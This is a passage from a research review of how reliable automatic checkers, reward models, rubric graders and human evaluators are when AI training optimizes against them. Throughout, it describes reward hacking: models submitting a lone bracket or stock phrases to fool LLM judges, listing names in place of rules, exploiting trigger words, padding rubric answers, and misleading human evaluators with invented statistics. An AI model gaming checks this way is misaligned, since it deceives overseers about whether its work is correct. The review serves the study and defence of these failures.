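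Stroebl and colleagues also found that answers accepted after many attempts were less reliable than those accepted early. They explain this by differences in task difficulty, since each attempt at a task is independent of the last. They illustrate it with a simple probability model, using values estimated for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model. For Llama, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program on each attempt, and the other 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the incorrect ones. A program that passes on the first attempt is then correct 84% of the time. If the first attempt fails, the task is probably hard, so a program that first passes on the second attempt is correct only 58% of the time, and one that first passes on the third only 42%.

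In this model, one attempt per task gives a right program on 56% of tasks, a wrong but accepted one on 11%, and nothing on the rest. With unlimited attempts, the share of tasks with a right program rises to 72% and the share with a wrong one to 28%, so resampling adds slightly more wrong programs than right ones. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit is two attempts, even if computing costs nothing. On the actual HumanEval data, when a wrong program was counted as doing four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models tested.

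Later work supports the cap but also finds that the false-acceptance rate depends on which model wrote the programs. Iyengar found that the tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. This is consistent with the finding that weaker models' passing programs are more often wrong, because that finding concerns the share of passing programs that are wrong, while Iyengar's rates are the share of wrong programs that pass. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and that the tests accept all right programs. By the odds rule, 88% of the weak model's passing programs are right, compared with 97% of the strong model's. The strong model does better because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though the tests accept a larger share of them. So a false-acceptance rate measured on one producer can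 be badly wrong for another, even if neither has tried to exploit the checker.

The same effect matters when developers use resampling to collect training examples, as many do. *Mining or Synthesis?*, a 2026 paper on training models for mathematical reasoning, proves that the more attempts a problem needs before one passes, the more likely that pass is to be false. If the checker accepts 1% of wrong solutions and 2% of all solutions to a problem pass, about half of those passes are false. Checks by human experts showed the same trend. A large share of the solutions that developers collect by resampling heavily on hard problems may therefore be wrong.

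Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check solutions with correct final answers for flawed reasoning. They found flawed solutions with correct answers across all the models and problem sets they studied, and neither more sampling nor tree search fixed the problem. These false positives most distorted a common score, the share of problems on which at least one of N attempts reaches the right answer.

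### Low average error and high regret

Many checkers give a score instead of a verdict. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a network called a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the producer to score highly on it. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) ask when a low average error in the reward model guarantees a good producer.

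Regret measures how far the producer falls short of the best achievable true reward, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst achievable. The reward model's error is an average over its training data. Optimizing the producer changes which outputs appear (distribution shift), so the average may be a poor guide to the model's error on the new outputs.

In one of the paper's examples, someone asks a chatbot how to build a bomb. The chatbot can refuse, explain in plain English, or explain with a cat emoji in place of every space. Suppose the true rewards for these answers are 1, 0 and 0, and the answers make up 50%, 49.9% and 0.1% of the reward model's training data. A reward model that scores the first two correctly but gives the emoji answer 1.1 has an average error of only 0.0011. A producer that maximizes this score always gives the emoji answer, so its regret is 1, the worst possible.

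A small enough error does rule this out. The reward model can score the emoji answer at least as highly as the refusal only if its average error is at least 0.001, so below that level the best-scoring producer refuses. Fluri and colleagues prove more generally that if the data give every possible case some probability, then for any limit on regret, a low enough average error keeps regret below it. Their guarantee requires an error proportional to the probability of the rarest case, and they show that this requirement cannot be loosened by more than a factor of √2. A language model has so many possible answers that the required error is far too small to achieve.

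In practice, developers reduce the error to some level, say 0.01, and stop. The guarantee then fails whenever some kind of bad behavior makes up less than 1% of the data. Collecting more emoji answers removes one such gap, but there may be others. If there are more than 100 distinct ways to disguise a harmful answer, at least one must make up less than 1% of the data, so no choice of data is safe in the worst case.

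RLHF usually regularizes training by penalizing movement away from the starting model. The standard penalty is a constant λ times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The best producer under this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(score/λ). Suppose λ is 0.1 and the starting model gives the three answers in the same proportions as the data. With a score of 1.1, the emoji answer appears only about 0.5% of the time, so the penalty works. With a score of 2, it appears 98% of the time, although the reward model's average error is still only 0.002. Fluri and colleagues prove that RLHF can fail like this whenever, for every prompt, the starting model gives some bad answer a low enough probability.

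The theorems allow the mistaken score to be arbitrarily high. If scores could not exceed 1, the penalty would keep the emoji answer 500 times rarer than the refusal in this example. But capping scores does not solve the problem when right answers are also rare. With a deterministic checker that gives only 0 or 1, the penalty preserves the relative frequencies of accepted outputs, so the producer that is right once in 1,000 tries would still reach only 8.7% accuracy.

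These are worst-case results, so a dataset counts as unsafe if even one bad reward model has a low average error. Lukas Fluri notes in a summary of the paper that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and that it is unclear how many of the failures seen in practice have this cause. The theorems show that a low test error is not a guarantee, but not how often it misleads.

### An accurate reward model that teaches slowly

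An accurate reward model can still train a producer slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define accuracy as the share of pairs of outputs that a reward model ranks in the right order. A model that scores three answers 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 can have perfect accuracy, but scores this close together give the producer little information about how to change. The paper calls the spread of scores over the producer's likely outputs the reward variance. It proves that as this variance shrinks, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as one over the variance's cube root. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a producer arbitrarily more slowly than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly but gives a high score to one good output.

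An experiment tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong existing reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. Shrinking the differences between the true reward's scores while keeping their ranking gave a perfectly accurate reward model with a variance of 0.11. Five ordinary reward models ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own outputs correctly, but had variances between 0.31 and 0.63. Training with the perfectly accurate model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training with one ordinary reward model raised the true reward more than training with the unshrunk true reward itself.

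The result is about training speed, and the advantage of imperfect reward models can disappear with enough training. Their gains levelled off earlier, and the true reward sometimes fell as the producer exploited their errors. Razin and colleagues also show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal when it is used only to pick the best of several finished outputs.

This creates a tension for checkers that accept or reject. If a checker accepts a share q of outputs, its reward variance is q(1 − q). When the producer is right once in 1,000 tries, a checker that accepts no wrong answers has a variance of about 0.001. The leaky checker with a 1% false-acceptance rate has more than ten times that variance, but nearly all of the difference comes from rewarding wrong answers.

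### When average accuracy is enough

An average error rate measured on a sample of outputs remains informative if the producer's later outputs stay close to that sample. Let C be the largest factor by which selection or training makes any output more common than it was in the sample. Each output's contribution to the average error then grows by at most a factor of C, so the new average error is at most C times the old one. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves a version of this bound for reward models and shows that it is tight, because the errors may lie where the producer's outputs have become most common. When C is small, the original sample covers the new outputs well.

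This bound shows why weak selection is fairly safe. Picking one of N honest outputs can make no output more than N times as common, so C is at most N. If 0.1% of honest outputs are wrong but accepted, choosing one of four by any rule gives such an output at most 0.4% of the time. But the bound is useless for a producer that learns to write one bad string every time, when honest producers write it once in a million outputs, because C is then a million.

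*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies the usual method of picking the highest-scoring of N answers. It proves that this method can work as well as any other if coverage is good and N is well chosen, but gets worse if N is too large. In the paper's experiments on school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the reward model's scores kept rising. The paper's alternative method limits how much more likely an answer can become than it was under the starting model, and does not get worse as N grows. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proposes improving coverage itself by collecting new labels on the kinds of outputs that training is likely to reach.

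Even strong selection can be harmless if the checker makes only certain kinds of error. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses training with a checker whose errors depend only on whether an output is right or wrong. In its model, if the checker accepts right outputs more often than wrong ones, errors slow learning but it still reaches perfect accuracy. A preregistered training study on code, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), likewise found no growth in false acceptances.

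The cap on resampling doesn't apply to training, because resampling applies the odds rule once and training can apply it repeatedly. Suppose each round of training reproduces outputs in proportion to how often they pass. If every wrong output has a fresh 1% chance of passing each check and every right one has a 95% chance, each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 95. Three rounds raise the share of right answers from 0.1% to 99.9%. But suppose one wrong string always passes and starts as one in a million outputs. Its share relative to the right answers grows by about 5% each round, because they sometimes fail, and it overtakes them after about 135 rounds. So the optimistic result depends heavily on the assumption that no wrong output passes more reliably than the right ones.

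The string can do this only if the producer writes it at least once. In Rad and colleagues' model, training never creates an output whose starting probability is zero. Language models normally give every string some probability, so in practice it matters whether the string turns up during training. If its probability is one in a trillion per output and does not rise during training, a run with ten million samples has about one chance in 100,000 of producing it. A producer that can read the checker's code may be able to find the string without relying on chance.

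## Training experiments with automatic checkers of maths, logic and code

In five studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers tested whether training leads a producer to a checker's bad strings. They trained language models against flawed checkers of maths answers, logical rules and computer programs, and judged the outputs by a better standard than the checker to see whether a rising reward meant better work. In four of the studies, at least one producer learned to earn reward for wrong outputs. The fifth, on code, found almost no harm.

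### A more accurate checker that was easier to fool

A program can check a model's final answer to a maths question by comparing it with a key. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used programs of this kind on questions from four training collections. The programs were judged against GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which also compared each answer with the key and agreed closely with two people on a sample of 200. The programs had a precision of over 99%, so nearly every answer they accepted was right. But their recall, another name for completeness, averaged only about 86%, because their fixed rules don't cover every form a right answer can take. For instance, an answer of 45° was rejected because the key gave the same angle as π/4. Stronger producers had more right answers rejected in this way, because they solve more of the questions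 with complicated answers.

A language model can often detect when two differently written answers are equal, so Huang and colleagues added one as a second stage to check answers that the rules had rejected. They used a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. They also fine-tuned a copy on about 20,000 of the model's own judgements that matched GPT-4o's, partly to make its reasoning more concise. Fine-tuning improved the checker by the usual measures, raising its precision on the rejected answers from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62.

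Huang and colleagues trained the producer, an open 7-billion-parameter model called Qwen2.5-7B, with the rules alone, with the original second stage, and with the fine-tuned one. At each saved checkpoint, they had GPT-4o grade the producer's new answers to a sample of 1,000 training questions. The reward stayed close to GPT-4o's grades in the first two runs. In the run with the fine-tuned checker, the reward jumped after about 450 steps, but GPT-4o's grades did not rise with it. Accuracy on test questions then fell, and training eventually collapsed. The producer had learned to submit a single punctuation mark or a long string of nonsense.

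The best checkpoint from each run does not show this. When GPT-4o graded six maths benchmarks, the best average was 58.4% with the rules alone, 60.4% with the original language model as a second stage, and 59.9% with the fine-tuned one. A developer who stopped training in time would have gained from either language model, but could not have told when to stop from the reward alone.

In one transcript, the problem required a sum equal to 0.3, and the producer's whole answer was an opening bracket. The checker wrongly accepted this answer after interpreting the bracket, in its written reasoning, as a set containing 0.3 and treating such a set as equivalent to the number.

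The accuracy figures were measured on another model's honest answers, so they could not have predicted this. The fine-tuning examples came from a similar source and taught the checker little about junk answers. Fine-tuning may also have made the checker too lenient. To raise its recall, it had to recognise equivalent answers in unfamiliar notation, which can also lead it to accept a stray bracket as correct. This explanation fits the transcript, but Huang and colleagues did not test it.

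The researchers measured how often junk passed, using 13 kinds of junk answer on about 471 problems. Of the six kinds they report in most detail, fine-tuning made five more likely to pass. For example, answers that opened with a claim that they were correct passed 35% of the time, up from 22%. The pass rate for gibberish fell from 21% to 11%, yet gibberish was one of the two things the producer learned to write.

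Two other checkers, both called xVerify, give a verdict without written reasoning and accepted at most 1.1% of any of these six kinds. Huang and colleagues suggest that junk can disrupt written reasoning, so that the checker can end up using an assurance in the answer as a premise. But the xVerify models had also trained on about 190,000 examples of their own, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of that training from the effect of omitting written reasoning. Huang and colleagues also do not report training a producer against either xVerify model.

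### Near-empty answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a failed training run. The producer was again Qwen2.5-7B, and the checker was a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family. The checker compared each response with a reference answer. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of the responses consisted of the same stock phrase, which introduced a line of reasoning but gave none. The checker rated about 90% of the responses correct.

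Zhao and colleagues then submitted ten near-empty answers to every question in five test collections. Some were blank or contained only punctuation, and the others were stock phrases that announce a solution without giving one. None can be right, so every acceptance is an error. The 72-billion-parameter checker accepted them 67% of the time on average, and 91% of the time for the worst pairing of answer and collection. The average and worst-case rates were 15% and 54% for GPT-4o, and 12% and 58% for Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025.

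To defend against near-empty answers, the researchers retrained a smaller checker, with 7 billion parameters. They added 20,000 examples to 160,000 ordinary ones, each containing only the first sentence of a solution and labelled as wrong. The new checker accepted the ten near-empty answers only 0.1% of the time, although none of them had appeared in its training data. On VerifyBench, a public test of checkers with human labels, it scored 94.5%, and the 72-billion-parameter checker scored 94.3%. On a harder version of the test, their scores differed by six points. Both differences were far smaller than the difference in how often the two checkers accepted near-empty answers, which was 0.1% for the new checker and 67% for the larger one.

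This defence worked against ten fixed answers. Zhao and colleagues do not report training a producer against the new checker, which would have searched for answers it still accepts. They did search 1.5 million short texts for new phrases close in meaning to the known ones. All six that they tried fooled GPT-4o on some questions, but they do not report testing these phrases on the retrained checker. The retrained checker still accepted a lone colon on 2.9% of the questions in one collection. Because they ran it in a deterministic mode, it would accept the colon on those questions every time, so its worst-case rate W remains 1.

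Zhao and colleagues also removed the question from the prompt, so that the checker saw only the response and the reference answer. This cut the 72-billion-parameter model's false acceptance rate from 88% to zero on school arithmetic, but only from 62% to 50% on general reasoning questions. The researchers suspect that large models solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of the submitted one. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the fine-tuned checker saw the question and the original did not, so some of the fine-tuned checker's extra weakness may have come from the prompt.

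Checkers that give verdicts without written reasoning can still be fooled. The general-purpose models in Zhao and colleagues' main test gave only verdicts, and one of them, Llama 3 70B, accepted 81% of the near-empty answers. Asking for reasoning and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the acceptance rate of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model from 67% to 51%, but raised that of the 7-billion-parameter version from 13% to 40%. Specialized training probably explains more of xVerify's resistance than its lack of written reasoning does.

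GPT-4o's weakness also matters because Huang and colleagues used it as their reference check. If it accepted some of the producer's junk, it would have made the gap between reward and correctness look smaller. So the gap they found is real, but finding no gap in their other runs is weaker evidence that there was none.

### Lists in place of rules

A checker can make no mistakes about what it tests and still accept a wrong answer. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) used puzzles about toy trains in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains, including details like their colours, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The task is to find a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". Many different rules can be right, so the usual checker runs the submitted rule and tests whether it labels every listed train correctly.

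A list of the eastbound trains by name also passes this test, though it contains no rule, and some models submitted one. Others wrote what looked like a rule, but its conditions only named particular cars, which is harder to spot by eye.

Helff and colleagues expose such answers by checking each one again on a copy of the puzzle in which every train and car has a new name but colours and other properties stay the same. A rule about red cars works equally well on the copy, but a list of the old names fails because those names no longer exist. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle and fails on the copy. The method requires only the model's output, so it works on commercial models whose internals are secret.

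Helff and colleagues gave 1,000 puzzles of increasing difficulty to a range of models. GPT-5 nano, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, took the shortcut on 368 puzzles, while the full GPT-5 took it on 4. GPT-5 mini took it on none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high. More than 90% of the shortcuts were on the harder half of the puzzles. Eight models that had not been trained with verifiable rewards, as far as they know, took no shortcuts.

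This comparison does not establish that training on verifiable rewards caused the shortcuts. Helff and colleagues had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and GPT-5 nano alone took nearly three-quarters of the shortcuts. Olmo 3 is an open model whose publicly documented training included verifiable rewards, and two versions of it took none. Olmo 3.1, a later version with more of this training, took 13.

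Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with the usual checker and one with a checker that rewarded success on renamed puzzles. With the usual checker, scores on the original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. Then the score on the original puzzles kept rising while the score on the renamed puzzles levelled off. By the end, they were about 3.5 points apart, with a maximum reward of 10. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero. There was only one run of each kind, so the timing and size of the gap could differ in a repeat.

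The renamed puzzles also have a loophole, because a producer could list the eastbound trains by describing all their cars instead of naming them. Such a list would still pass after the renaming, but it would not be the general rule that the puzzle asks for.

### Planted errors in arithmetic

These three studies found flaws in checkers that already existed. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted the flaws themselves, which let them vary one at a time. Their producers learned to add and subtract strings of decimal numbers. An exact answer exists for every problem, so the reference check was perfect. They ran 500 training steps per error, always on new problems, and then tested each producer on 500 more:

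| Error planted in the checker | Correct, Qwen3 1.7B | Correct, Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
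| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

False rejections mostly slowed learning, because the producer could change its format and continue. Even a checker that rejected every correct answer written in English only delayed progress. The Qwen model switched to Chinese. The Olmo model kept using English but inserted repeated words that confused the language detector, so false rejections can also lead a producer to game a checker.

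Systematic false acceptances did lasting damage. When the checker accepted near misses, the false-acceptance rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every response then got the same reward, so training had nothing left to reinforce and progress stalled. The initial rate did not predict how bad the result would be. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, which halves the range of accepted errors, the initial rate was lower but the final result was worse.

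The two trigger words had such different effects because the producers used them differently. They used "certainly" as a polite opening to a calculation that was usually correct, whereas with "python" they wrote imitation code and then made up its output.

To test this explanation, Egashira and colleagues took 51 three-word phrases that the Olmo model already used in 5% to 15% of its responses, and trained one producer per phrase with a checker that accepted any response containing it. They also measured how much better or worse than average the responses containing each phrase were before training, which they call the phrase's conditional advantage. Common phrases led to collapse if they came from worse-than-average responses, and to a plateau if they came from better-than-average ones. Rarer phrases from worse-than-average responses tended to die out. For example, "reason step by" and "let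 me verify" had almost the same negative conditional advantage, but "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of responses at the start and led to a final accuracy of 2%, while "let me verify" appeared in 5.9% and led to a final accuracy of 89%, about as good as with an exact checker.

The effect also depended on how reliably "python" passed. When it was falsely accepted only 80% of the time, training slowed badly but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the producers stopped exploiting it and learned almost normally. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which training favours a bad string because it passes more reliably than right answers do.

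Using the exact checker on one step in ten was enough to prevent most of the stalls, though the "python" runs needed it every second step. The producers usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. The main patterns held across three repeats and in a model with 32 billion parameters, but these results all come from one simple task with errors much cruder than most real ones.

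### Leaky code tests that did little harm

The strongest contrary evidence concerns errors that nobody planted. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang trained small models on MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. One group of runs earned reward by passing these leaky tests. The other had to pass the roughly 105 extra tests per exercise from MBPP+ instead. Everything else was the same, including the 250 training exercises, 400 steps and five random seeds. Zhang fixed the main predictions and analysis method before collecting data, so the main result could not depend on choosing a favourable analysis afterwards.

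The main question was whether training on leaky tests would lower performance on 292 new exercises, graded by extra tests, by 1.5 percentage points or more. It did not, as models trained on the hardened tests finished 0.20 points ahead, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests showed no clear trend, at 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The leaky tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points compared with the hardened tests.

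Zhang audited all 2,821 programs in the main experiment that had earned reward but failed the extra tests, and found that 47.6% were actually wrong. In many of the other cases the extra tests were at fault, for example because they rejected correct code or used invalid inputs. The uncertainty range is wide (36% to 61%) because the errors cluster on a few exercises. The audit was exploratory and its rules changed during the work, though each change could only lower the share, which began at 69%. For two other small models, the shares were 45% and 63%.

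Several findings suggest that training merely rewarded mistakes the models already made. Untrained models wrote the same kinds of wrong program. On the exercise with the most persistent error, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the producer was not repeating one string that passed. A scan for known tricks, such as code that tampers with its own grading, found none. Before training, Zhang also sampled 16 programs per exercise from the starting model and recorded the share that passed the leaky tests but failed the extra ones. This share closely tracked where false acceptances later occurred, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

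Zhang also ran a preregistered continuation of 800 steps with the two other models. False acceptances did not grow in any of the 12 runs. This is good evidence against growth for one model, but the test of the other was too weak and would have missed a rise of about four points more often than not.

The 0.75-point bound is less reassuring given that training improved the models' scores on new exercises by only about two points in total. The data don't rule out that the leaky tests lowered scores by more than a third of that gain. The small gain also means that training changed these models far less than it changed Egashira and colleagues' producers, whose accuracy rose from about 20% to 90% with a clean checker.

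### Why the results differ

Training length is a possible explanation, but step counts are a poor way to compare it because steps vary so much in size. Zhang's main runs stopped at 400 steps, and Huang and colleagues' producer looked healthy for 450. That producer wrote 8,192 responses per step, or about 3.7 million before the reward and the reference check diverged. In the arithmetic experiments, near misses took over after about 13,000 responses. The amount of training needed depends heavily on the flaw, and in Zhang's continuation, doubling the training did not produce growth.

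The type of flaw probably matters more. A stray bracket or a stock phrase can pass on thousands of different questions, so each success makes the producer more likely to use it on the next one. The errors in MBPP's tests are specific to particular exercises, so a program that wrongly passes as a sorting function is useless when the next exercise is about dates. A bracket is also far easier to write than a solution, whereas a subtly wrong program is not much easier to write than a right one. When right and wrong programs both pass, training gives them the same weight, so it doesn't push the producer from one to the other.

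Difficulty can change this, because the standard formula gives a passing response more weight when fewer responses pass. A shortcut gets a weight of about +2.6 if it is the only one of eight responses to pass, compared with +1.7 if two pass. On hard tasks, shortcuts may be the only responses that earn any reward, which could explain why Helff and colleagues found most shortcuts on their hardest puzzles. In Zhang's experiments, every passing program was a false acceptance in 12% to 14% of the groups where at least one program passed. But the falsely accepted programs differed from exercise to exercise, so the producer had little to generalize.

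The producer also has to write the exploit before training can reinforce it. When Egashira and colleagues started from a model already trained to follow instructions, it never wrote the word "python", and the planted flaw had no effect. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tests this idea on language-model checkers that compare answers with a reference. It measures the "exposure" of each kind of wrong answer by combining how often the checker accepts it with how often the starting model writes it. Over 24 training runs, exposure ranked an exploited kind above an unexploited one 97% of the time. The false-acceptance rate alone did so 94% of the time, and the checker's accuracy on a fixed test set did so 38% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

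Exposure fits most of the five studies, including Zhang's finding that errors stayed where the starting model had already made them. A larger or more capable producer may reach flaws that Zhang's models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, could not, and its errors may be harder to detect. In a separate exploratory test, Zhang asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much stronger model, to tell correct programs from incorrect ones that had passed the leaky tests. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly about 89% of the time when the small model had written them, but only 62% when it had written them itself. The two sets of programs also differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that a stronger model's errors are harder to detect.

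Measuring exposure in advance works best for exploits that the starting model already writes fairly often. Zhang's audit sampled 4,000 programs for the training exercises. If a universal exploit appeared once in 100,000 responses, a sample of that size would have about a 4% chance of including it. At that rate, a training run as long as Huang and colleagues' would produce the exploit about 37 times, and each time it passed, training would make it more likely.

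## Rubric graders and human evaluators when answers are optimized for approval

A question like "what should I do about my back pain?" has no answer key. A good reply has to be accurate, relevant and safe, and no program can test for all of that. To train models on such questions, developers often write a rubric, a list of criteria for one particular question, each worth some number of points. A language model, the grader, reads the answer and decides which criteria it meets. If criterion k is worth wₖ points and sₖ is 1 when the grader credits it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

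R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Suppose the rubric for the back pain question gives 5 points for naming the symptoms that need urgent care, 3 for explaining the usual cause and 2 for advising gentle movement. An answer credited with everything except the cause gets a reward of 0.7. Developers can inspect and correct a list like this much more easily than a single score for overall quality.

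This reward can go wrong in two ways. The grader can make a mistake, such as awarding the 5 points for urgent symptoms to an answer that only says to see a doctor "if it gets worse". The rubric can also be incomplete. Because no criterion covers doses, an answer can fairly earn all 10 points and still recommend a dangerous dose of a painkiller.

### A weak grader and a strong one

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a version of the small Qwen2.5-7B model on about 12,500 medical questions or 19,800 science questions. In each domain, one run used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. As a reference check, a panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against the same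 rubrics. The panel played no part in training.

Before training, the strong grader agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both domains, while the weak grader agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. The gap looked smaller when Mahmoud and colleagues compared both graders with human experts, who had marked answers written by GPT-4. On a 100-point scale that gives passes and fails equal weight, the strong grader scored about 80, the same as the panel members, and the weak grader scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

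Training made the difference much larger. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues checked the criteria for which the producer had newly gained credit, and counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it. With the weak grader, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, and the reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Producers with 14 and 32 billion parameters scored higher with the panel, but under the weak grader their share of wrong credits rose by about as much as the small model's.

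Part of that rise may come from how the share is calculated. If a grader's verdicts fluctuate, some criteria gain credit by chance at every checkpoint, and these make up a larger share of the new credits once real improvement slows. But the medical answers did get worse on HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The producer trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong grader improved until about step 350 and kept its gain.

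Most of the wrong credits were for near misses. Across 53,447 cases, the grader had accepted part of a criterion that required several things (36%), credited something the answer only implied (35%), or accepted a related but different point (29%). The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The producer's answers elicited more of the errors that the grader had been making from the start, and the producer did not discover anything like the stray bracket that passes on every maths question.

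In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a grader, which let them reproduce reward hacking reliably and identify when it began.

In ordinary training, developers don't know the biases in advance. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that can help them decide when to stop training and needs no outside judges. They showed the producer the rubric, had it write answers, and calculated how much less likely it would have been to write those answers without seeing the rubric. This gap shrinks as the producer learns to meet the rubric without being shown it. With the weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. The signal can show when the producer has stopped learning to meet the rubric, but it doesn't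 measure the rubric's quality.

### Better marks for worse answers

To test the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it. In the medical run with the strong grader, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by about one point, but factual correctness fell by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9.

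The make-up of the rubrics probably explains the decline. About 90% of the points rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Fewer than 9% depended on the answer being true or on leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the share of "contains something" criteria that the producer met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of the other criteria it met fell from 52% to 50%. Its answers became almost three times as long and contained more false claims. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether rebalancing the points would prevent the decline.

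A stronger grader reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.3 points to 1.0 in medicine, and from 1.7 to 0.3 in science. But even in science, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on only 38% of questions when it judged without the rubric. A perfect grader would not close the remaining gap. In the back pain example, it would give full marks both to a short, accurate answer and to one that adds the dangerous dose, so training would not discourage including the dose. If longer answers also meet more criteria, training favours them, even though each added sentence could introduce an error.

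The comparison without rubrics is also weak, because its judges were told to count false claims and mark down long lists containing errors, which are the faults that training had introduced. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it was still a choice. All the judges were language models, which may share blind spots, and each setting had only one training run.

Some newer methods try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step so that the rubric keeps changing during training, but it can't penalize a fault that no criterion covers. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training starts, which works only if a person or model thinks of the fault in advance.

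### People with three to ten minutes

People can notice faults that a rubric doesn't list, so human evaluators might catch what rubric graders miss. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how reliable human judgement is when models are trained for approval. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, small even then, using rewards meant to imitate human approval, and paid people to judge the models' outputs from before and after training.

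In one task, the model answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had access to the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each one. They could run the program and write their own tests.

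| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In all three settings, evaluators approved more outputs from the trained model than from the untrained one, although the share of correct outputs barely changed. In the first setting, they misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's outputs, which is worse than a coin toss. They used their full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's, so they had not become careless.

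The trained story model invented statistics and quotations, and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so evaluators relied on running tests. Its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. The tests used in training resembled the simple ones people tend to write, so what the model learned from them also worked on the evaluators' tests.

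### The dispute over the cause

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the original paper's code and found serious problems. In training, the software cut each story off after fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the story, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. In a rerun of the original setup, the producer chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time and argued for it regardless of the question.

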